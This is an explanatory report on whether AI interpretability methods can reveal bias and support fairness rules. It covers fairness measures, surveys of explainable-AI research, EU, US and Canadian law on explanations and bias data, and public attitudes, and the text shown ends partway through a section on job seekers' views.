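# Whether interpretability methods can detect bias and help enforce ethical standards in AI

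## Bias, explanations and the claim that one reveals the other

Interpretability methods are meant to show how an AI model reaches its outputs. Researchers also call the field explainable AI. An explanation is whatever such a method produces for a reader. For example, when a bank refuses a loan based on a model's recommendation, an analyst can run a method on the case, and the explanation might be a ranking of the applicant's details by their influence on the refusal, or a sentence giving reasons for it.

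Interpretability research grew because models became hard to understand. Early credit-scoring formulas had a handful of inputs with a weight for each, so anyone who had the formula could see how it produced a decision. A deep neural network passes its input through millions or billions of numerical operations, too many for anyone to follow by eye. Organisations use both kinds of model to help decide who gets credit or a job interview and who is investigated for welfare fraud. Some now use language models, which read and write ordinary text, for the same purpose.

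Many people expect explanations to expose discrimination in AI systems, and to make ethical rules enforceable by giving a regulator or a rejected applicant something to check. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that covered explainability also covered fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (Baker and Xiang, 2023) compared 18 frameworks from academics, governments and companies, and found fairness in all of them and transparency in 17. Some laws also require organisations to explain their decisions. But listing fairness alongside explainability doesn't show that explanations make a system fairer, or even that they reveal when it is unfair.

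### Direct and indirect bias

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination. A model has direct bias if it disadvantages a group by using the protected attribute itself, as when a lending model takes sex as an input and lowers women's scores. It has indirect bias if it disadvantages the group through proxies, which are unprotected inputs that correlate with a protected attribute, as postcodes often do with race. Removing sex from the lending model's inputs ends the direct bias but may leave the indirect bias unchanged.

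US employment law has a similar pair of ideas, disparate treatment and disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the law covered the practice anyway, according to the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The legal categories do not match the technical ones exactly. Disparate treatment depends on intent, so an employer who picks a postcode rule to keep out one race discriminates intentionally, even though the model never receives race as an input.

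### Group fairness and individual fairness

Group fairness compares statistics between groups. Its simplest form, demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions. If a screening model approves 60% of men and 42% of women for interview, the selection-rate ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, where 1.00 would be exact parity.

US agencies have long compared that ratio with 0.8. Four of them adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, and the regulations of the EEOC (2024), the federal agency for employment discrimination, still included the guidelines' "four-fifths rule". Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the rate for men is 60%, the threshold is 48%, so a rate of 42% for women is below it. The rule is only a rule of thumb. A smaller gap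 can count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. For example, if an employer approves six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but approving one more woman would raise it to 0.83.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards race-based decisions. OPM, the US government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from the federal hiring rules. The EEOC has sent a proposed withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet been issued, and that final action was planned for November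 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The ratio is still a good measure of demographic parity, whatever a court may conclude from it.

Demographic parity does not depend on whether the decisions were correct. A second group measure, equal error rates, compares how often the model makes each kind of mistake for each group. It is met when the model rejects the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, and accepts the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women.

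These measures can conflict. Suppose a warehouse job really does require a forklift licence, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. Of these, 600 men and 420 women hold a licence. The employer could approve every licence holder and nobody else, or approve 600 men and 600 women.

| | Approve licence holders only | Approve 600 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 600 | 600 |
| Women approved | 420 | 600 |
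| Selection-rate ratio | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Unlicensed men approved | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Unlicensed women approved | 0 of 580 | 180 of 580 (31%) |

The first policy makes no errors for either group, so its error rates are equal, but it fails demographic parity. The second achieves parity by making errors for women that it does not make for men. A better model would not resolve this conflict, because the two groups differ in the qualification the job requires. Which policy is fairer depends on matters outside the data, such as whether local employers spent years offering forklift training only to men.

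Individual fairness, the other main family of definitions, requires a system to treat like cases alike. Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, note that people may find this more intuitive than group statistics, but that it needs detailed assumptions about which cases are alike. In the forklift example, an unlicensed woman gets an interview and an unlicensed man does not, so on the obvious reading of "alike" the second policy violates individual fairness too. Someone who blames the licence gap on past exclusion might say the two are not alike.

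### What goes into an explanation and what comes out

The most common interpretability method for bias work is feature attribution. It takes a trained model and one case, and returns a number for each input, giving that input's share in the output. The two best-known versions, LIME and SHAP, get their numbers differently. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records what the model does with each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results; the weights in that formula are the explanation, and they hold only in the neighbourhood of that one case. SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats inputs as players in a team, compares the model's output with and without each input across combinations of the others, and averages the differences. The shares then satisfy

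output for this case = average output + sum of the attributions.

If a lending model's average score is 0.55 and one applicant scores 0.35, SHAP might assign −0.15 to existing debt, −0.10 to income and +0.05 to years in the current job, which add up to the difference of −0.20.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's inputs that would have reversed its decision, usually an unwelcome one. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £4,000 more a year. Researchers also use such changes to look for bias, by changing only the applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the decision changes.

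An inherently interpretable model, such as a short scorecard, a small decision tree or a logistic regression with few variables, needs no separate explanation method because people can read the full rule it applies to everyone. Alikhademi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the risk labels of COMPAS, a commercial tool for forecasting reoffending, using records of US defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had published. The weights showed that being under 25 and being African American contributed most to a "high risk" label. The logistic regression was right 74.5% of the time and a neural network 73.8%, so in this instance the readable model was no less accurate. Baker and Xiang point out that even simple models get harder to read as variables are added.

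A saliency map is a heatmap of the regions of an image that most influenced a classifier's label. It is roughly the image equivalent of feature attribution for tabular data.

Language models offer two further sources, their chains of thought and their activations. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Given an instruction and a CV, for example, the model writes its reasoning and then its decision. It generates this reasoning a piece at a time, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation that produced the answer, even though it reads like a statement of reasons. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers record them and look for patterns that track a concept such as sex. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations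 into many separate features that people can label. Researchers also use steering, in which they change the activations along a chosen direction and check whether the output changes.

All of these except the inherently interpretable model raise the problem of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. LIME's linear formula only approximates the model, so it can be wrong. Pi cites experiments in which researchers scrambled models' internal parameters or training data and found that many explanation methods failed to reflect the model's actual logic.

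### Seven claims about fairness

Baker and Xiang write that explanation techniques are "highly suited to revealing a model's biases". In their example, if SHAP or LIME reveals that an applicant's gender was the largest contributor to the refusal of a home loan, the model has a clear bias that its developers must correct. They conclude that explainability is the foundation of responsible AI, which could not exist without it.

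Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, set out to see what researchers actually mean when they write this sort of thing. They searched research databases for work published from 2016 up to September 2022, cut 1,003 records down to 122 articles, and followed citations from those until they had 175. They then extracted the statements that linked explanations to fairness and sorted them into seven recurring claims. In plain words, these hold that explanations:

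1. help to achieve fairness, in no specified sense;
2. let people report whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness;
3. let people trace where formal unfairness comes from;
4. let people reduce formal unfairness;
5. inform people's own judgement of whether a system is fair;
6. make people perceive a system as fairer;
7. let people build their own, non-formal ideas of fairness into a system or its decisions.

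"Formal" here means anything with a mathematical definition, such as demographic parity or a similarity rule for individuals.

Deck and colleagues distinguish observing unfairness from changing it. Reporting that a model relies on sex, or tracing a gap in approval rates to one input, informs people but does not change the model, as mitigation does. Some of the surveyed methods do both. They run LIME, and if a protected attribute ranks high, they drop it, retrain, and combine several such models into one. Even if LIME was right that the model relied on sex, the retrained model may still approve far fewer women because it uses proxies for sex. Raising people's sense of fairness is a separate goal, which can be met while the model stays just as unfair. Deck and colleagues argue that the better aim is calibrated perception, where people regard a system as fair if and only if it is.

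The appendix to the survey lists which articles support and which criticise each claim. About 60 articles support the claim that explanations let people report on formal fairness, and 10 criticise it. Nearly 50 support the claim that explanations inform human judgement, and nearly 40 criticise it. The claims about tracing and reducing formal unfairness each have roughly 40 articles in support and two critical. Researchers therefore disputed the technical claims, including the one closest to "explanations detect bias", much less than the claim about human judgement.

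Six of the seven claims concern what people will be able to do, judge or feel once they have an explanation, but only 29 of the 175 articles study human participants. 84 articles test methods on models and data, and 76 contain conceptual work such as frameworks and arguments. Some articles fall into more than one of these three groups.

### Where the claims fall short

Deck and colleagues make three complaints about claims that link explainability to fairness, the first being that they are vague. They quote a 2020 review by Arrieta and colleagues that describes explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models", and a guide that makes understanding a system's inner workings a precondition of its fairness. Both claims are easy to refute. Explanations are not necessary for demographic parity, since anyone with the decisions and the group labels can calculate it without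 them. Nor are they sufficient for fairness, since a scorecard that openly deducted points for being a woman would be perfectly readable and still unfair.

Their second complaint is that many authors never say why the thing they detect is wrong. Under a common test, a model is unfair if it uses a protected attribute. That may be right for home loans, but it rests on the assumption that the remaining differences between groups come from personal choices. College admissions are harder, because richer applicants can pay for test preparation and retake the exam. The same score may therefore predict different things about students from different groups, and a model that uses group membership can sometimes be both more accurate and fairer to the disadvantaged group. In that case, an explanation would correctly show that the model uses race without showing an injustice.

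The last complaint is that the claims go beyond what the methods can show. Some researchers treat a low attribution for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. Deck and colleagues answer that a low attribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for parity, because other inputs can carry the same information, and because when groups differ in what the model predicts, the model may reach parity only by using the attribute. They add that the popular forms of LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between inputs, and that a company can manipulate them to produce innocuous explanations.

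Alikhademi and colleagues found the same mismatch in practice. They scored four explanation tools against a list of features that a person looking for bias would need. The tools were LIME, IBM's AI Explainability 360, the importance scores of a random forest (a model built from many decision trees), and the weights of a logistic regression. All four could identify influential variables. None let the user mark an attribute as sensitive and see its effect on performance, and only IBM's toolkit compared accuracy across groups. The scores show whether a feature existed, not how well it worked, and they describe the tools as they were in 2021. Even so, they weaken the case for recommending such tools as off-the-shelf bias detectors.

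Ethical standards cover more than bias, and here too explanations are only partly suited to enforcing them. Deck and colleagues cite a classic list of what makes a procedure fair: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and correctability. An explanation may sometimes help suppress bias, but correctability requires an appeals process in which someone has the power to change the decision.

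The survey's search ended in 2022, so it mostly concerns classic prediction models and has little bearing on chains of thought or activations. More recent reviews also do not support the broad claim that explanations reveal bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats explanations as one incomplete route to accountability and warns against using them blindly, partly because they do not always reflect how the model works. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) goes further, arguing that methods that explain a finished model from its inputs and outputs alone cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

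### The rival method

The obvious alternative is an output audit, which tests for bias by comparing a system's decisions or errors across groups, or across paired cases, without looking inside the system. The 0.70 in the interview example and the error rates in the forklift table both came from output audits. In a paired test, an auditor submits two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compares the decisions. A counterfactual explanation that changes a protected attribute makes the same comparison, so the two approaches overlap.

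Output audits also have limitations. Auditors must know, or be able to estimate, who belongs to which group. To calculate error rates, they also need true outcomes, but a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Most importantly, a gap in approval rates does not identify its cause, which a developer needs to know to repair the model. Plaintiffs in US disparate-impact cases must also isolate the particular practice responsible for a disparity, a requirement the Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to apply more strictly. Explanations are most promising here, since a method that correctly identified the input behind a gap would provide information that approval rates alone do not. Deck and colleagues report that some researchers nonetheless hold that fairness audits do not require explanations.

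In one study that Baker and Xiang present as evidence, researchers trained models to predict reoffending by juveniles, using fixed inputs such as sex and nationality, changeable inputs such as school performance, or both. LIME showed that the models relied on the fixed inputs wherever they had them, and Baker and Xiang describe LIME as essential to revealing the bias. But the harm was that the models wrongly labelled men and foreigners as likely reoffenders more often, and the researchers could have found this without LIME by comparing errors across groups. Comparing the models trained on different inputs also showed that the fixed ones made disparities worse. LIME's own contribution was to indicate which inputs the models relied on, which is useful but falls well short of discovering the bias.

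The other three fairness examples also pair an explanation with a measure of fairness across groups. A framework for auditing medical diagnosis first calculates disparity scores by sex, ethnicity and insurance status, then explains individual misclassifications. A loan tool lets users mark decisions as unfair and adjust the weights, and its designers judged the result by its disparate impact. A system called Gopher starts from a gap found by an audit, then removes subsets of the training data and recalculates the fairness measure to find which records drive the gap.

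When researchers report that an explanation revealed bias, it is worth checking whether an audit comparing the model's outputs had already found it, or would have, and what the explanation added.

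## What laws and regulators require explanations to show

Lawmakers can make an organisation give reasons to a person it has turned down, document how its system works, or compare its results across groups. The main laws on AI and automated decisions mostly require reasons and documentation. Their texts show what legislators want explanations to do, but not whether explanations can do it, because a parliament can require an accurate account of a neural network even if no one knows how to give one.

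### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was hard to understand.

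The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where the law permits such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the business that receives it relies on it heavily. A person scored this way can therefore demand an explanation from the agency.

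The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide the information. The company disclosed some of it and withheld the rest as a trade secret, citing an Austrian provision that excluded access in such cases. This part of the account comes from Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, and three of the post's authors are listed among Dun & Bradstreet's lawyers in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In a final decision, an Austrian court ruled that the company had infringed the GDPR. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

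The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach the result, according to IDPC's *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

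The customer might learn from such an explanation that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract, and she could then check whether the company had her address history right. If she learned that a different recorded sex would have changed the result, she would have strong evidence of direct bias. But the Court did not say which changes a company has to report, and few companies would voluntarily report that a customer's sex affected the result.

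The Court ruled that companies cannot rely on trade secrets for a blanket refusal of access. A company that wants to protect information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude access as a general rule, as the Austrian provision did.

### Whether the ruling helps people contest decisions

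Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, argues that explanations of this kind may placate people without helping them contest anything. The Court excluded information too technical for a lay person, such as the formula and the training data, so the company chooses what goes into the explanation, and it has an interest in not being held to account. It may also have several explanations to choose from, since different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same model. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". His abstract for *Dun & Bradstreet* is more balanced, describing the ruling as a "pyrrhic victory" for contestation that both strengthens and weakens people's ability to assess AI systems.

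Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, reads the same ruling more favourably. He thinks it settles a long debate by confirming that people can demand an explanation of the specific decision about them, rather than only a general description of the system. He considers counterfactuals an adequate way to deal with opaque models. He also notes that when someone needs the algorithm to assess what the company has said, a national court must consider disclosing it, if necessary only to the judge.

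Metikoš slightly overstates his case about accuracy, because a company that gives a false explanation has not described the procedure it "actually applied". His stronger point is that the recipient cannot check the explanation. Radtke relies on courts and authorities to check it, but Metikoš expects them to be too overloaded to do so quickly. The Dun & Bradstreet case, a dispute over a €10 contract, supports him. The Vienna court made its reference in February 2022 and waited three years for the ruling.

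Neither author claims that the ruling helps find bias across groups. A judge who obtained the algorithm could in principle have an expert run it on thousands of other people's records, but that would be an output audit, which the right to an explanation does not include.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates lifts or medical devices. It places most duties on the provider, which builds the system, and some on the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these systems by purpose, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits.

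Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from a system listed in Annex III, other than a safety component of critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

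In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call the right to an explanation under Article 86 the only right in the strict sense that the EU AI Act gives affected people. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations. Its advocates wanted to close a gap in the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions many lawyers thought did not apply once a human had reviewed the case, even if the human tended to defer to the machine. Suppose a recruiter has a language model rank 300 CVs, reads the top 20 and picks five people to interview. A rejected applicant can use Article 86 to ask what part the ranking played, even though a human made the final choice.

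It is unclear how much Article 86 adds, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for Article 86, but they think the article still covers somewhat more decisions than the GDPR does. Radtke sees little difference in scope and expects Article 86 to be used mainly to reveal the system's role in the procedure, including how several AI systems interacted. Metikoš hopes the Court will one day read the article as requiring inherently interpretable models in high-stakes cases. Its wording does not mention other applicants, so even under that reading the rejected candidate would learn how the model ranked her but not how it ranked women.

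### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus. The amendment delayed most duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

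Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, which is still the general start date in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

A deployer could still object that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

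Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle because it exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The text exempts the operators of these systems from "this Regulation", which would include Article 86, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as an exemption from the high-risk requirements. A bank that keeps using an unchanged credit model from 2025 might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under the Act, though the GDPR could still require one. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

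Lawyers seem to have paid little attention to the question. Neither Cooley nor Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, mentions Article 86 when listing what took effect in August. The GDPR may also change. Kowalski reports that a second omnibus, which would amend it, was still before the European Parliament that month.

### What providers must tell deployers

Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly, and to supply instructions. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output and, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific groups of people on whom the deployer is meant to use it. An employer that buys a screening tool would learn more about bias from these group performance figures than from explanations of individual decisions.

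The Act does not specify which explanation method would satisfy Article 13, or how faithful it has to be. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), a team that included legal experts and engineers, applied the Act to a real hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, they found that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements and contains little about the needs of end users, in this case the coordinators who decide which patients can move to another ward. They expect explanation methods to help with transparency and human oversight, but conclude that such methods cannot meet all the obligations by themselves.

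Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. Annex IV requires it to include the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Under Article 77, as amended, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain such documents through the national market surveillance authority. The AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, can order the operators it supervises to give it access to their systems and explain them. A regulator with access to a system could run its own output audit instead of relying on documents that depend on what the provider chose to measure.

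### Looking for bias in data

The EU AI Act's main provisions on detecting bias do not mention explanations. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. A sensible provider would also compare the model's test results across groups, but Article 10 does not explicitly require this or name a measure of fairness.

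Comparing a model's decisions across groups requires data on who belongs to each group, and the GDPR heavily restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A company that wants to know whether its model rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority may therefore have no lawful way to record who belongs to that minority. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can usually compare men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

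The Omnibus added a new Article 4a, which lets a provider of a high-risk system use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, pseudonymise them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. Most of this restates the old Article 10(5), which the Omnibus deleted.

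Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, mention risk-scoring tools for public permits, where bias could exclude certain groups from public services. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but Cooley notes that Parliament and the Council restored the requirement of strict necessity.

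This permission has applied since the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, well before the duty in Article 10 begins. But the extension to deployers and other systems expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so looking is optional, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out.

The safeguards also bar other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, which on a plain reading makes it hard to bring in an independent auditor. If the company deletes the data after correcting a bias, it may need to collect them again to check that the correction still works a year later. Even so, Article 4a shows that EU legislators accept that finding bias often requires data about protected groups, and that they did not assume a good enough explanation would make those data unnecessary.

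### The missing standard on bias

The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are responsible for writing them. Once a reference to a harmonised standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, is still a draft, so following it carries no presumption of compliance. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for bias without specifying how to measure it or how large a gap is acceptable. Because fairness measures can conflict, a provider without a finished standard can choose the measure on which its system looks best and defend the choice as reasonable.

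### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot give only its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach the required score as the reason.

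Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of a car. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

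For credit scores, the commentary accepts at least two ways of picking the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below all applicants. These can give different answers, as with this made-up scorecard:

| | Income | Time at address | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 20 | 5 | 15 |
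| Average for those at or just above the pass mark | 30 | 8 | 17 |
| Average for all applicants | 32 | 22 | 20 |

The applicant lost the most points on income (10) when compared with people who barely passed, but on time at her address (17) when compared with everyone. Either factor could lawfully come first in her letter. SHAP raises the same issue because its attributions also depend on the average it compares a case with. If time at address is a proxy for being a recent immigrant, she would not learn that from either version of the letter.

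The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain. It added that methods for explaining a finished model only approximate it, and that lenders who use them must be able to check the accuracy of the approximations. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on a sample form when the real reason was more specific. These circulars address Metikoš's worry about accuracy more directly than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

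An agency can drop guidance quickly, and the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once in May 2025. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act, the regulation and the official commentary, not from the circulars.

Regulation B also makes it harder for lenders to compare groups. It generally forbids them to ask applicants about race, religion or national origin, so a credit card company may send thousands of accurate refusal notices without knowing how refusal rates differ by race. Analysts often have to estimate race from names and addresses. Mortgages are one exception, and lenders must collect data on mortgage applicants' ethnicity, race and sex.

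### Colorado and Canada

As passed in 2024, Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to give reasons for adverse decisions. They had to assess each system's impact every year, including any foreseeable risk of discrimination. After an adverse decision, they had to tell the person the principal reasons, how and how much the system had contributed, and what kinds of data it had used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to revise it.

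The assessment was the part more likely to uncover indirect bias. But unlike New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools, the Colorado text did not require a particular statistic, so two deployers could have complied using very different tests.

Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, treats explainability and bias as part of model risk. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and due to take effect on 1 May 2027, covers AI models as well as older ones. Banks and insurers have to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and document, review and monitor it according to that rating. The guideline addresses explainability and bias mainly to protect institutions from bad models, and it does not give borrowers a right to know why they were refused.

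### What each rule requires

| Rule | Reasons for one person | Documentation | Group statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, on request | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No | Yes, instructions for deployers | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 10 | No | No, but providers must examine their data for bias | No measure prescribed |
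| AI Act, Article 4a | No | Record of why sensitive data were necessary | Permits use of the data needed |
| US Regulation B | Yes | Records of applications | No |
| Colorado's law, as passed in 2024 | Yes | Yes, impact assessments | No measure prescribed |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | No | Yes, for each model | No measure prescribed |

Rules that require reasons for individual decisions mostly don't require group statistics, and collecting the reasons afterwards would not make up for the missing statistics. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 300 men and 450 women, and truthfully tells each of them that they have spent too little time in their current job. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, the bank approved 70% of the men and 55% of the women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.79. If 1,000 men and 1,500 women applied, it approved 70% of both. The 750 letters would be identical in the two cases.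 Telling the cases apart requires a count of approved applicants, whom the letters don't cover because the bank didn't have to explain its approvals.

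## What users ask of explanations, and what explanations do to trust

Surveys in Britain and the United States leave little doubt that people want explanations of AI decisions, so laws that grant a right to reasons meet a real demand. Companies and researchers often also argue that explanations help people understand a system and therefore trust it, but the evidence for this is weaker. On average, explanations are associated with only slightly higher trust, and in some recent experiments they also led people to accept more of an AI's wrong answers.

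### What the public asks for

The fullest British evidence is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey conducted with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents responded, 62% of those invited. Respondents were told that many AI systems aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that "it may not always be possible to explain" how a system made a decision. After considering several statements about this trade-off, 62% of respondents thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more.

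The 62% who apparently wanted explanations seem to include people who chose the statement that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. The report's text puts this group at 37% of the public. *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary by NatCen, which ran the fieldwork, gives 31%. If the 62% does include them, at least half of those who apparently wanted explanations also wanted a human to decide, which no interpretability method can provide.

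On a separate question about what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% of people chose laws and regulation, 65% chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions, and 61% chose information on how an AI system had made a decision about them. But few people know where to ask for that information. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

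American surveys have found similar wishes. In May 2024, Consumer Reports asked 2,022 adults to imagine that an algorithm had determined whether they got a job interview (*Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*). Of these, 83% would want to know what specific information about them it had used, and 91% would want the chance to correct errors. Unlike the British question, these mentioned no trade-off, so the high figures are unsurprising. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026)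 reports that patients also want to be told, and that many are unsure whether their doctors use AI.

These surveys covered disclosure, reasons and corrections, which concern one person's case. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covered testing instead. After reading a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, 79% of its 1,202 American respondents favoured requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use. The test would check for biased decisions, among other things. Similarly, 78% favoured letting the government audit programs already in use. The samples and wording differ too much for a close comparison, but auditing a program's outputs appears to be about as popular as giving people reasons for decisions.

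In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US citizens, only 32% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions. But people don't necessarily want to check AI systems themselves. Participants in BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a UK study of algorithms in the public sector, had little personal interest in the details of how the algorithms worked, but still thought that all of this information should, in principle, be available to citizens and experts.

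### What job seekers, recruiters and developers want

Surveys show little about what people would do with an explanation. Interviews and focus groups show more, though they involve far fewer people. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), commissioned by the UK's data protection regulator, drew on four online focus groups with 33 recent job applicants. The researchers weighted the sample towards groups that biased algorithms might harm, and filled one focus group mainly with people who disliked automated decisions. The study can therefore indicate the range of views, but not how common each one is.

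The job seekers complained that rejection emails gave no specific reasons. One graduate had to pump up virtual balloons without bursting them, and could not tell whether the game measured a skill. Participants wanted to know when employers used automation, what data it processed and how it reached decisions. They also wanted personal feedback and a human who could notice what the system had missed, such as a disabled applicant's need for adjustments or relevant experience described in unusual words. Some thought a machine might be fairer than an interviewer who is biased by someone's age or looks, because it would at least be consistent.

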